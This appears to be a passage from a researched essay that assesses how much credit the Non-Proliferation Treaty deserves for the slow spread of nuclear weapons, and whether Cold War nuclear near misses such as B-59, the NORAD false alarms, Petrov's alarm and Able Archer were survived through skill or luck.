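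Predictions that nuclear weapons would spread widely also reflected what many experts believed. Carl Robichaud's article in Asterisk cites a review by Moeed Yusuf, who found that an overwhelming majority of the classified and academic studies written between 1949 and 1964 regarded further spread as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it was physically able to. People who thought this way would naturally count every capable country as a future nuclear power.

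In January 1966, two and a half years before the NPT opened for signature, intelligence analysts predicted in a new estimate that only India was likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years. They picked out Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa as the countries most likely to want the bomb over the following decade, though they thought all three would need substantial outside help. Of these four countries, all but Egypt went on to build one. The 1966 forecast, unlike the 1963 one, therefore leaves hardly any gap between prediction and outcome to explain.

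After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, the CIA listed ten potential nuclear states. But by 1985 American analysts conceded, in a memorandum that Lavoy quotes, that the incentives to go nuclear "have not been as strong as once thought". McNamara's and Kennedy's numbers look most like worst-case estimates based on which countries could build weapons. They were reasonable as warnings, but some of the gap between them and the outcome is forecasting error rather than the effect of any treaty.

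### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it seems, because the governments that most wanted nuclear weapons mostly stayed out of the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, South Africa joined after dismantling its weapons, and North Korea left before its first test.

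A hypothetical example shows how badly this selection effect can mislead. Suppose ten of a hundred countries want the bomb, and the treaty influences none of them. Of the ninety uninterested countries, 85 sign because they give up nothing they want by signing. Only three of the ten interested countries sign. A researcher who counts weapons programmes will find them in 3 of 88 members and 7 of 12 non-members, or about 3 per cent against 58 per cent. The treaty would appear very successful even though it had no effect.

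The people drafting the treaty knew about this selection. In July 1965, *Attitudes of Selected Countries on Accession to a US-Soviet Co-sponsored Draft Agreement* (Hughes, 1965), a State Department intelligence paper, was already assessing which of the countries able or inclined to build a bomb would be receptive to signing.

Some members may have joined reluctantly. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a government that planned to build a bomb, joined because of pressure from allies and the offer of nuclear technology, and then found that inspections and the threat of punishment kept it from building one. It also describes a country whose leaders ratify the treaty and whose later, more ambitious leaders regret it but cannot expel the inspectors without revealing their plans. In both cases the treaty makes a difference. But a reluctant member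 has every reason to pose as a willing one, so the data do not show which members were reluctant.

### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

The most serious attempt to overcome this problem is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. CSIS reports that thirteen earlier quantitative studies had looked at the treaty and the spread of nuclear weapons. Six found that proliferation was lower where the treaty applied, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

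Fuhrmann and Lupu's unit of analysis is the country-year, for example Brazil in 1980. They first use measured characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year. They then match country-years with very similar estimates where one country had joined and the other had not. They reason that two countries with the same estimated likelihood of joining should have had about the same interest in acquiring nuclear weapons, so the non-member's behavior can be used to estimate what the member would have done without the treaty. Finally, they run a regression on the matched sample.

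They estimated that the probability of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. If membership caused the whole difference, it cut the pursuit of weapons by more than four-fifths. They also found that membership had a significant effect on whether countries acquired the bomb.

The weakness of matching is that it cannot adjust for characteristics it leaves out. The most important one, a government's interest in nuclear weapons, is also the hardest to measure because governments hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this, and they calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to overturn their result. Recoding one or two cases can also change a finding, because very few countries have built a bomb and scholars disagree about when secret programmes began and ended.

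Two further doubts seem to matter more for the size of the treaty's effect than for whether it had one. First, some countries decided against nuclear weapons before they joined. South Africa had a programme only as a non-member, but it gave up its bombs two years before it signed. A model that doesn't account for the earlier decision will attribute its effect to the treaty. Second, a government under American pressure to abandon a programme was usually under pressure to ratify too, so an estimate of the effect of membership may well include the effect of that pressure.

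CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but wonders whether the question is "fundamentally unidentified", economists' term for a question that no available data could settle. That seems about right. The result makes it hard to argue that the treaty had no effect, but it should not persuade anyone that the treaty was responsible for four-fifths of the slowdown in the spread of nuclear weapons.

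### Protection with a threat attached

For countries under American protection, there is a strong rival explanation. Its usual form, that an ally with a nuclear guarantee does not need its own bomb, does not account for the allies that wanted one anyway. Of 27 countries that the United States protected during the Cold War, twelve explored or pursued nuclear weapons. They included Britain, France, West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which had large numbers of American troops or American nuclear weapons on their soil.

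That count comes from the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy, who argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that a country in real danger can never be sure its protector will stay, so it will want both a guarantee of protection and a bomb of its own. To stop it, the protector has to threaten to leave unless the ally gives up its weapons programme, and promise to stay if it does. The threat works best on an ally that cannot defend itself alone. In *Article Review 50* (2016), Nicholas Miller, who studies American non-proliferation policy, finds the West German evidence convincing but complains that the theory is vague about how much reassurance is enough.

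South Korea and Taiwan both gave up weapons programmes under American pressure. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began his after the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971. He arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but dropped the purchase in 1976 after American officials warned that the whole relationship was at stake. Taiwan gave way at about the same time, tried again, and gave way again in 1988, when the United States had its research reactor shut down. Taiwan had been a party to the NPT since 1970 and South Korea ratified it in 1975, but both continued their weapons work after joining.

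There is some dispute about which kind of pressure restrained allies' nuclear programmes. In *Atomic Assurance*, Alexander Lanoszka examined West Germany, Japan and South Korea in detail and five other cases more briefly. According to the summary in HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka’s Atomic Assurance*, he concluded that American coercion played a smaller part than people assume, and that an ally's economic or technological dependence did more to halt or reverse a programme. On either account the leverage came from the alliance, so the distinction hardly matters for judging the treaty's effect.

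### Sanctions that worked before anyone used them

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. Miller attributes the drop to an American policy that dates from 1976, when Congress began to make economic and military aid conditional on nuclear restraint.

Sanctions have a poor reputation for preventing proliferation because they visibly failed against Pakistan and North Korea. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that this reputation is another selection effect. A government that fears losing American trade and aid never starts a programme, so it never appears in a list of sanctions cases. The governments that do start have little to lose or have decided to accept the losses. Sanctions rarely stop them, and these are the only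 cases anyone sees. Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), adds an exception. Sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of being punished. He uses Taiwan as a case.

The timing supports his argument about sanctions. Countries kept starting nuclear weapons programmes through the decade after the NPT came into force in 1970, whereas the decline follows the sanctions laws fairly closely. Julia MacDonald, reviewing his later book in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, found the emphasis on sanctions convincing from the mid-1970s onwards. But in the same years, exporting countries drew up a list of equipment that they would sell only under safeguards, and then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales further. NPT membership also nearly doubled between 1970 and 1975. A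 graph of new programmes cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of sanctions.

The treaty and the American laws are connected. The first of these laws, the Symington amendment of 1976, penalised countries that traded in uranium-enrichment equipment without accepting IAEA safeguards. Congress needed a standard of acceptable nuclear behaviour, and the inspection system provided one.

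### The superpowers as accomplices

The United States had no such leverage over Eastern Europe. In McNamara's table, the entries for East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland read "USSR prohibits" instead of giving a number of years to a first test. American officials counted on Soviet self-interest to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. *Memorandum from Conger to Brubeck, September 27* (Conger, 1962) enclosed a letter to McNamara whose writer had "a high degree of confidence" that Moscow would keep an agreement not to hand over nuclear weapons, because it did not want even its allies to have them. In the 1960s, Egypt's President Gamal Abdel Nasser asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear arms, and both refused. Egypt abandoned the effort after it lost the 1967 war.

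Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman build a theory on this shared interest in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). In their theory, the superpowers have to work together to coerce countries that want the bomb, because otherwise a country can play one superpower against the other. But coercing every country would demand far too much of them, so most countries have to comply willingly, in exchange for benefits such as civilian technology and the knowledge that their neighbours are complying too. The regime thus combines a superpower cartel that coerces a few countries with a bargain that most countries accept, and each depends on the other.

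They tested this on cases in which states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and found that the superpowers reacted as the theory predicts. They conclude that the regime, meaning the treaty and the enforcement around it, substantially reduced proliferation. They inferred this reduction from their theory, whereas Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to measure it directly. Even so, their argument is a useful corrective to the habit of setting the treaty against power politics, as if only one of them could have mattered.

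A prediction from the time also supports the enforcement side. Roswell Gilpatric's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation advised President Johnson that other countries were unlikely to forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. The superpowers' arsenals kept growing for another two decades, yet most countries still did not acquire nuclear weapons.

### Countries that stopped on their own

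Many countries gave up pursuing nuclear weapons without anyone threatening them. Sweden had been working towards a bomb since the late 1940s, and McNamara thought it was two or three years from a test. But the bomb was expensive, it competed with aircraft and ships for the defence budget, and the governing Social Democrats were divided over it. Sweden wound the programme down during the 1960s, before the treaty opened for signature. Switzerland also gave up largely because of the cost, according to a 2026 Minval article on nuclear history and AI.

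Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme with military potential, and each suspected the other. After elected governments replaced military rule in the 1980s, the two countries opened their nuclear plants to each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency. Both joined the NPT only later, so their obligations under the treaty did not end the rivalry.

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. It began a crash programme in 1973 and had six bombs by the time it stopped in 1989. By then the Cold War was ending and apartheid was close to collapse, so the government expected neither a Soviet-backed invasion nor a long future in power. The NPT's role came afterwards, when inspections of the dismantled programme let the government prove to outsiders what it had done.

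These cases weaken the claim that American power slowed the spread of nuclear weapons almost as much as they weaken the claim that the treaty did. They also suggest that many candidate countries never wanted the bomb very much, as the motivation column had indicated in 1963.

### The countries that built it anyway

India had one of the strongest motives to build nuclear weapons, because it had fought a war in 1962 with China, which had since acquired them. It also had no American alliance to lose. Its 1974 test used material from supposedly peaceful facilities. Lavoy notes that the 1966 American estimate had expected safeguards to catch any significant diversion of nuclear material, and that analysts trusted safeguards much less after India's test.

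Pakistan followed India in seeking nuclear weapons. Its leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had said that his people would eat grass or leaves if necessary to get a bomb, and sanctions did not change the policy. The United States also applied them inconsistently. It cut off aid in 1979, then resumed it on a large scale in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The 1966 estimate had warned that the superpowers might not put non-proliferation ahead of their other aims. Israel benefited from similar priorities. American presidents pressed it during the 1960s to open its Dimona reactor to proper inspection, but largely stopped from 1969.

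None of these three broke the NPT, because none had signed it. North Korea signed in 1985 and secretly extracted plutonium while it was a member. Inspectors later found a discrepancy in its account of its plutonium, but this did not stop the programme.

Minval's article concludes that the regime was almost powerless against a country determined to have the bomb and able to withstand outside pressure. This argument risks being circular if only governments that succeeded count as determined. A fairer test would include every government that persisted after it knew the consequences. Taiwan tried twice to develop a bomb and failed. After an Israeli air strike destroyed its reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme, which lasted until the 1991 Gulf War and the UN inspections that followed. Israeli aircraft destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Libya bought equipment for years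 before it gave up its programme under American and British pressure in 2003.

These four determined states all failed to get nuclear weapons, and all were members of the NPT. But other governments stopped each of them, using bombs, armies or leverage. The treaty helped by making the four states' conduct a violation, which gave others a justification for acting. In Iraq's case, the inspectors had missed most of the programme. It is hard to find a state that badly wanted a nuclear weapon, had the means to make one, and was stopped by the treaty and its inspectors alone.

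### West Germany with and without the treaty

If the treaty mostly affected countries that had the ability to build nuclear weapons and some interest in doing so, but had not committed themselves, West Germany is a good place to look for that effect. McNamara estimated that it would need four or five years to carry out a first test, and he rated its motivation as "moderate". West Germany also worried Moscow more than any other candidate did.

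By 1968, West Germany already faced several obstacles to building nuclear weapons. In 1954 it had promised its allies not to make them on its own territory. The promise did not cover production abroad, and in 1957 and 1958 West Germany discussed joint development with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power and ended the project. The test ban and the understanding over Berlin had since made an independent bomb much harder. Gerzhoy argues that German leaders were finally persuaded by the threat of losing the hundreds of thousands of American troops in the country. The Soviet Union might also have attacked to prevent a German bomb. *Stuck Onshore* (2024), an article about why American forces stayed in Europe, treats this danger as central, arguing that European allies could have afforded to balance Soviet power themselves, but that West Germany was too exposed to a preventive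 attack during the build-up.

The negotiation of the NPT briefly raised the risk of proliferation, because it led the United States to drop the multilateral fleet. In Miller's reading of Gerzhoy's evidence, that decision undermined West Germany's confidence in American promises, which had helped prevent proliferation, and led the West Germans to again consider acquiring nuclear weapons.

Article II of the treaty closed the gap in West Germany's 1954 promise by covering weapons built abroad. The treaty also made the promise binding towards the Soviet Union and subject to inspections. Because the same terms applied to Italy and Japan, a German chancellor could sign without accepting a special penalty for Germany. The treaty made a reversal more conspicuous too. Bonn could earlier have moved towards a weapon through a joint project or a clever reading of its pledge, but after ratification in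 1975 it would have had to withdraw openly or cheat under inspection. The obligation carried over when Germany reunified in 1990.

Without the treaty, West Germany probably still would not have had a bomb in 1975. It would still have had the American army on its soil and Soviet divisions across the border, and perhaps the multilateral fleet as well. But it would have kept the option more openly, and the Soviet, Polish and French governments would have watched it more nervously. The treaty turned a restraint that depended on American pressure into one that could outlast that pressure. This was a valuable change, though a count of nuclear powers in 1975 would not show it.

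### How much of the gap belongs to the treaty

The treaty came too late to deserve much of the credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons in the period Kennedy was talking about. He feared there would be 10 nuclear powers by 1970, but there were six: the four of 1963, plus China and Israel. The NPT came into force only in March 1970, so it can hardly explain why there were four fewer than he feared. He feared 15 or 20 by 1975, but there were seven, even counting India. By then West Germany had only just ratified the treaty, and Japan had not yet done so.

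Four of McNamara's eight countries never built a bomb: West Germany, Japan, Sweden and Australia. American protection and pressure mostly explain West Germany's restraint, and probably Japan's. Sweden had lost interest before it signed the treaty. Australia is the country whose course the treaty most plausibly changed. John Gorton, its prime minister in the late 1960s, wanted to keep the option of a bomb, and his government signed reluctantly in 1970. His successor shelved the reactor that would have kept that option open, partly because of its cost, and a new government ratified the treaty in 1973. Kennedy's forecast for 1975 was eight to thirteen nuclear states too high. On this evidence, the treaty might account for one or two of those states, and weak motives, alliances and an inflated forecast for the rest.

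The treaty probably deserves a substantial minority of the credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states low after 1975, but very little for the number being low by then. The CIA's list of ten suggests that the low number in 1975 could easily have been temporary, but it lasted. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired the bomb since India's test. The treaty gave countries with no superpower protector and no great desire for a weapon a way to see that their neighbours were abstaining too, which neither sanctions nor alliances did. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is what one would expect if that mattered. But the same years brought export controls, American sanctions laws and joint superpower enforcement, and nobody has found a way to separate their effects from the treaty's.

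## Was nuclear war avoided by skill or by luck?

During the Cold War, a leader could have chosen nuclear war, or an accident, a false alarm or a frightened officer could have started one that no leader wanted. The argument about skill and luck is mostly about unwanted war, and it rests on a handful of incidents, some supported by much better evidence than others.

### Cuba, October 1962

President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October, while his forces prepared to bomb and invade the island if the Soviet missiles stayed. The most dangerous day was 27 October, when a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had planned to respond to such a loss by bombing the anti-aircraft site responsible, but he decided to wait.

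That same day another U-2, which had left Alaska to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests, lost its way near the North Pole and flew over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it but could not climb high enough. American fighters went up to escort it home, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. Their pilots could have fired these without a code from Washington. The U-2 ran short of fuel and glided most of the way back. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a bomber. Hardly anyone disputes these facts, but their importance is less certain. For war to follow, the Soviet leadership would have had to treat a single aircraft as the start of an attack.

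American planners also misjudged the defences an invasion of Cuba would face. They had photographed a launcher for short-range rockets there, but they did not know that the Soviet force had nearly a hundred tactical nuclear warheads for use against landing troops and ships. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned this only in 1992, at a conference in Havana, where a Russian general said that the Soviet commander on the island had been free to use the short-range weapons if he lost contact with Moscow. Later documents weaken that claim. An order giving him this freedom had been drafted but not signed, and during the crisis Moscow told him not to use nuclear weapons without its permission. The weapons had no locks to enforce that instruction, and nobody can say whether officers under bombardment would have obeyed it. Kennedy did not know about the tactical warheads, which were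 one of the best reasons for caution, but he held off the invasion and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, so the officers never had to choose.

The submarine B-59 is the most famous case, and the evidence for it is the most tangled. It was one of four Soviet diesel submarines that left for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described temperatures reaching 50°C, sailors fainting, and days of explosions echoing through the hull as American ships dropped small charges to signal the submarine to surface. Contact with Moscow was unreliable, so the crews followed the crisis by listening to American public radio.

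There are two main versions of what happened next. Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio-intercept unit, told his to the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who published it in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, flew into a rage during the explosions, ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo, and shouted that they would die but sink the Americans. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

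Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, told the second version in 2012. In his account, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew just above it with searchlights on and fired their cannon alongside it. Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaller and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called the captain back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

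The National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, reports that two more of B-59's officers later confirmed the call for the torpedo. But none of these witnesses saw the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did see it. In his only known public account, a 1997 talk, he left out his own role and mentioned nuclear weapons only when quoting a newspaper headline. He said the lights had blinded the captain, who could not have given any order.

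The heroic version dates from a 2002 conference in Havana, where Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", a remark carried in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Nautilus has since reported that two officers wanted to fire at an aircraft carrier and that a third, Arkhipov, vetoed it. Neither Orlov nor Ketov described a veto. Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo, since several people on board said so and the navy had strong reason to hide it. How close he came to firing it is much less certain. Firing it would not have led automatically to general war, because Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond to the loss of his ships.

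### The NORAD alarm, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of papers prepared for President Jimmy Carter, explains that test software that simulated an attack had got into the live warning display. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that the display had shown more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

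The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. But the warning satellites and radars also sent their data directly to the command posts, and those data showed no attack. Officers noticed the mismatch within about a minute. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, senior officers on a conference call judged the attack spurious.

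Later accounts of that morning disagree on some basic points. Daryl Kimball (2019), who heads the Arms Control Association, writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had raised its alert. He was writing within two weeks and had access to the records, though he also had a reason to be reassuring. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline says instead that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Brown's memorandum.

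The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told in a call at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute away from waking the president when he learned that it was a mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. The June date fits the time of the call better, because Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated for the Armed Services Committee, put the start of that alarm at 2:26 a.m. in Washington in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*.

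Hart and Goldwater also described the three conferences that could follow an ambiguous signal. Duty officers first held a Missile Display Conference. If the threat still looked possible, more senior officers joined a Threat Assessment Conference. The president would join only at the third stage, a Missile Attack Conference, which no one had ever convened. The November alarm got as far as the Threat Assessment Conference.

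### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

On 26 September 1983 Oko, a Soviet early-warning system about a year old, reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, later said that the system showed one missile and then four more. He reasoned that it was wrong, because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and the ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators attributed the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

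In the popular story, Petrov was the only barrier to nuclear retaliation. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says he breached protocol, kept the alarm from his superiors and so averted a panicked response. In *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), the historian Simon Miles instead says that Petrov dismissed the alarm at once and the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted his conclusion, so his superiors did know. Miles relies on the Soviet missile-defence commander's memoirs, published in 1993, and a 2007 interview with Petrov. Both are recollections from at least ten years afterwards, and the popular version also rests largely on Petrov's memory.

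Petrov could not launch missiles himself. For a launch, his superiors and then the political leadership would have had to believe the warning and act on it within 25 minutes at most. Miles thinks the commanders' behaviour shows that they did not expect an attack. If they had been living in fear of one, he argues, they would have questioned a junior officer's quick dismissal of an expensive warning system. This is a good argument, but it only covers how they responded to a report that the alarm was false. If Petrov had told Moscow that the missiles were real, the same commanders would have had to find the mistake themselves, and nobody knows whether they would have.

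### Able Archer, November 1983

East-West relations were already very bad when NATO held the Able Archer 83 exercise. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. During the exercise, from 7 to 11 November, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the usual account, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real first strike and prepared to pre-empt it.

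This account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said that around 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram reporting an alert at American bases. He connected the fear to Project RYaN, a Soviet-bloc effort to spot the signs of a surprise nuclear attack. An American general, Leonard Perroots, had watched Soviet forces in Eastern Europe raise their readiness during the exercise and had advised against matching them. He later came to believe war had been close. In 1990 a presidential advisory board largely agreed with him, though it wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" and that the depth of their concern was hard to judge.

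Miles went through the archives of Moscow's former allies and came to the opposite view. He makes several points:

- Able Archer took place every year, and the East German military knew the script beforehand, including the nuclear stage. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war.
- RYaN was still a research project. Its planners intended to feed a computer with indicators such as full car parks at the White House and the mass slaughter of livestock, and they did not settle the list of 292 until 1986.
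- The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day on which the exercise moved to nuclear use.
- The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise. At the next one it decided not to shoot down any more foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace.
- Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram, and senior Soviet officers and diplomats, questioned after the Cold War, denied that there had been a war scare.

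He also observes that scholars who use Eastern archives tend to be far less alarmed than those who use only Western ones. Joseph Torigian's review of the article, *Article Review 1024* (2021), opens with other famous Cold War anecdotes that are probably false, such as the one about Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations.

Miles's evidence has a gap where it matters most, because the KGB's archives remain closed and retired officers have reputations to protect. American documents released in 2021, after he wrote, describe an alert in a Soviet air army in Poland that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. A commander could order such preparations as a routine precaution, without anyone in the Politburo fearing an attack. The claim that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a first strike now looks weak. The evidence better supports the milder claim that some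 Soviet units were unusually ready, in a month when a real accident could have done more harm than usual.

### Four explanations of non-use

The oldest explanation is deterrence, which rests on forces that can survive an attack and hit back. It explains well why neither superpower chose to attack the other. In 1962 the United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, but the chance that a few Soviet missiles would get through was enough to make Kennedy careful. Deterrence is less helpful in explaining why nuclear weapons were not used against targets that could not retaliate, as in Vietnam or in Iraq in 1991. Deterrence also makes accidents more likely, because a country that fears losing its missiles on the ground will want to be able to fire them within minutes of a warning.

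In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald offers another explanation, that a moral prohibition grew up after 1945 and leaders came to treat nuclear use as something a civilised state does not do. Her best evidence comes from wars in which the United States faced no nuclear opponent, fought badly or suffered heavy losses, and still refused to use the bomb. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said in 1953 that the taboo would have to be destroyed, which suggests that he already felt constrained by it. Sceptics reply that those wars offered few good targets, and that leaders worried about setting a precedent or provoking Moscow. In a survey experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist laboratory. About half preferred a nuclear strike when it was twice as likely to succeed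 as a conventional one. The public may therefore not feel the taboo very strongly, though presidents may feel it more because they would have to answer for the decision.

The explanation most favourable to policy is that safety engineering and crisis channels prevented nuclear war. Coded locks, duplicate sensors, conference procedures and the hotline of 1963 are all meant to stop an error or a misunderstanding from spreading. Robert McNamara is often credited with saying after the Cuban missile crisis that strategy was over and only crisis management remained. But when the psychologist James Blight met him in the 1980s, McNamara challenged the whole idea of crisis management (Cold War International History Project, 2024).

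Luck must be defined before it can be compared with the other three. Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar of nuclear weapons, counts an escape as lucky when the people in charge did not bring it about by controlling the situation. Something outside their control may have saved them, or their control may have failed in a way that happened to help, as when an officer ignores a procedure that would have led to disaster. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas argues that overconfidence in control is itself dangerous, and he finds some forms of it especially acute in France, his case study.

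On this view, crisis management gets too much credit because the managers usually write the history and know only part of what happened. Kennedy's circle remembered thirteen days of careful decisions. They had not known about the nuclear torpedo or the tactical warheads, so their memoirs could not include these dangers, which they had failed to manage. The peaceful outcome made their decisions look better informed than they were.

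People also mean different things by luck. Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, attributed the peaceful outcome to "plain dumb luck", according to Nautilus. He meant that Kennedy had rejected good advice and avoided war anyway. His complaint had nothing to do with submarines or lost aircraft, so it does little to support Pelopidas.

People can also disagree about whether the same rescue was skill or luck. Pelopidas co-wrote *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 review of thirteen near misses published by Chatham House, a London policy institute. Chatham House (2022), building on that work, notes that human judgment has frequently averted such incidents, that "sloppy practices" often caused them, and that experts dispute what counts as a near miss. Harold Brown would call such judgment part of the design, because the American system gave people the power to overrule computers.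 Pelopidas would ask whether a different person on duty would have done the same.

His question sometimes has an answer. In November 1979 and again in June 1980, officers at several command posts reached the right conclusion within minutes, which suggests that they succeeded because of their training and instruments. On B-59, if Ketov was right, avoiding the use of a nuclear weapon depended on a blocked stairway and on the brigade's chief of staff happening to sail on that boat rather than on one of the other three.

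| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | Where it has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Leaders hold back when they face retaliation and feel freer when they do not | No nuclear use in Vietnam or Iraq |
| Taboo | Leaders reject use that would help them, and give moral reasons in private | Few cases where the bomb was clearly useful |
| Safety and channels | Errors stop at planned checks, and do not recur after a repair | Test data caused false alarms in both 1962 and 1979 |
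| Luck | Errors stop through chance, or because someone broke a rule | The quick, repeated corrections of 1979 and 1980 |

Private records are the most useful evidence for telling whether a president held back out of fear of retaliation or disgust at nuclear weapons, since either motive can lead to the same public statement. For accidents, historians need the records of the people who caught each error, and evidence of what would have happened if they had not. Russian archives hold many of these records and remain largely closed.

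### Sagan's test of two theories

Scott Sagan, who also worked on the survey, has done the most systematic work on accidents. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tests two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology.

High-reliability theorists studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and concluded that an organisation can run a hazardous system with almost no accidents. Its leaders have to put safety first and pay for backups. It must let the people on the spot make decisions within a strong shared discipline, and it must learn from its mistakes.

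The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a gloomier conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Backups can make things worse by adding parts that interact.

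American nuclear forces looked like a strong case for the optimists because they were well funded, strictly disciplined and had never detonated a weapon by accident. Sagan therefore looked for incidents short of that which the theories would explain differently. He found many, including several caused by the safety measures themselves.

During the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm across the region. At Volk Field, in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. On 28 October, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon, and they told NORAD that a missile was about to hit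 Florida. NORAD learned that the report was wrong when no explosion occurred.

The accident at Thule, in Greenland, is the clearest example of a backup that added to the danger. The Air Force kept a bomber with hydrogen bombs circling near its early-warning radar there, so that if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed near the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion would have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, and would have looked to commanders in the United States like the start of a Soviet attack.

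Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured normal accidents theory. He was especially critical of how the military learned. He argued that commanders had careers and budgets to protect, so they tended to blame an individual or a cheap part and to treat a narrow escape as proof that the system worked. The National Security Archive applies his argument to the 1979 and 1980 alarms. Officials blamed the June 1980 alarms on a 46-cent chip, although Brown admitted to Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

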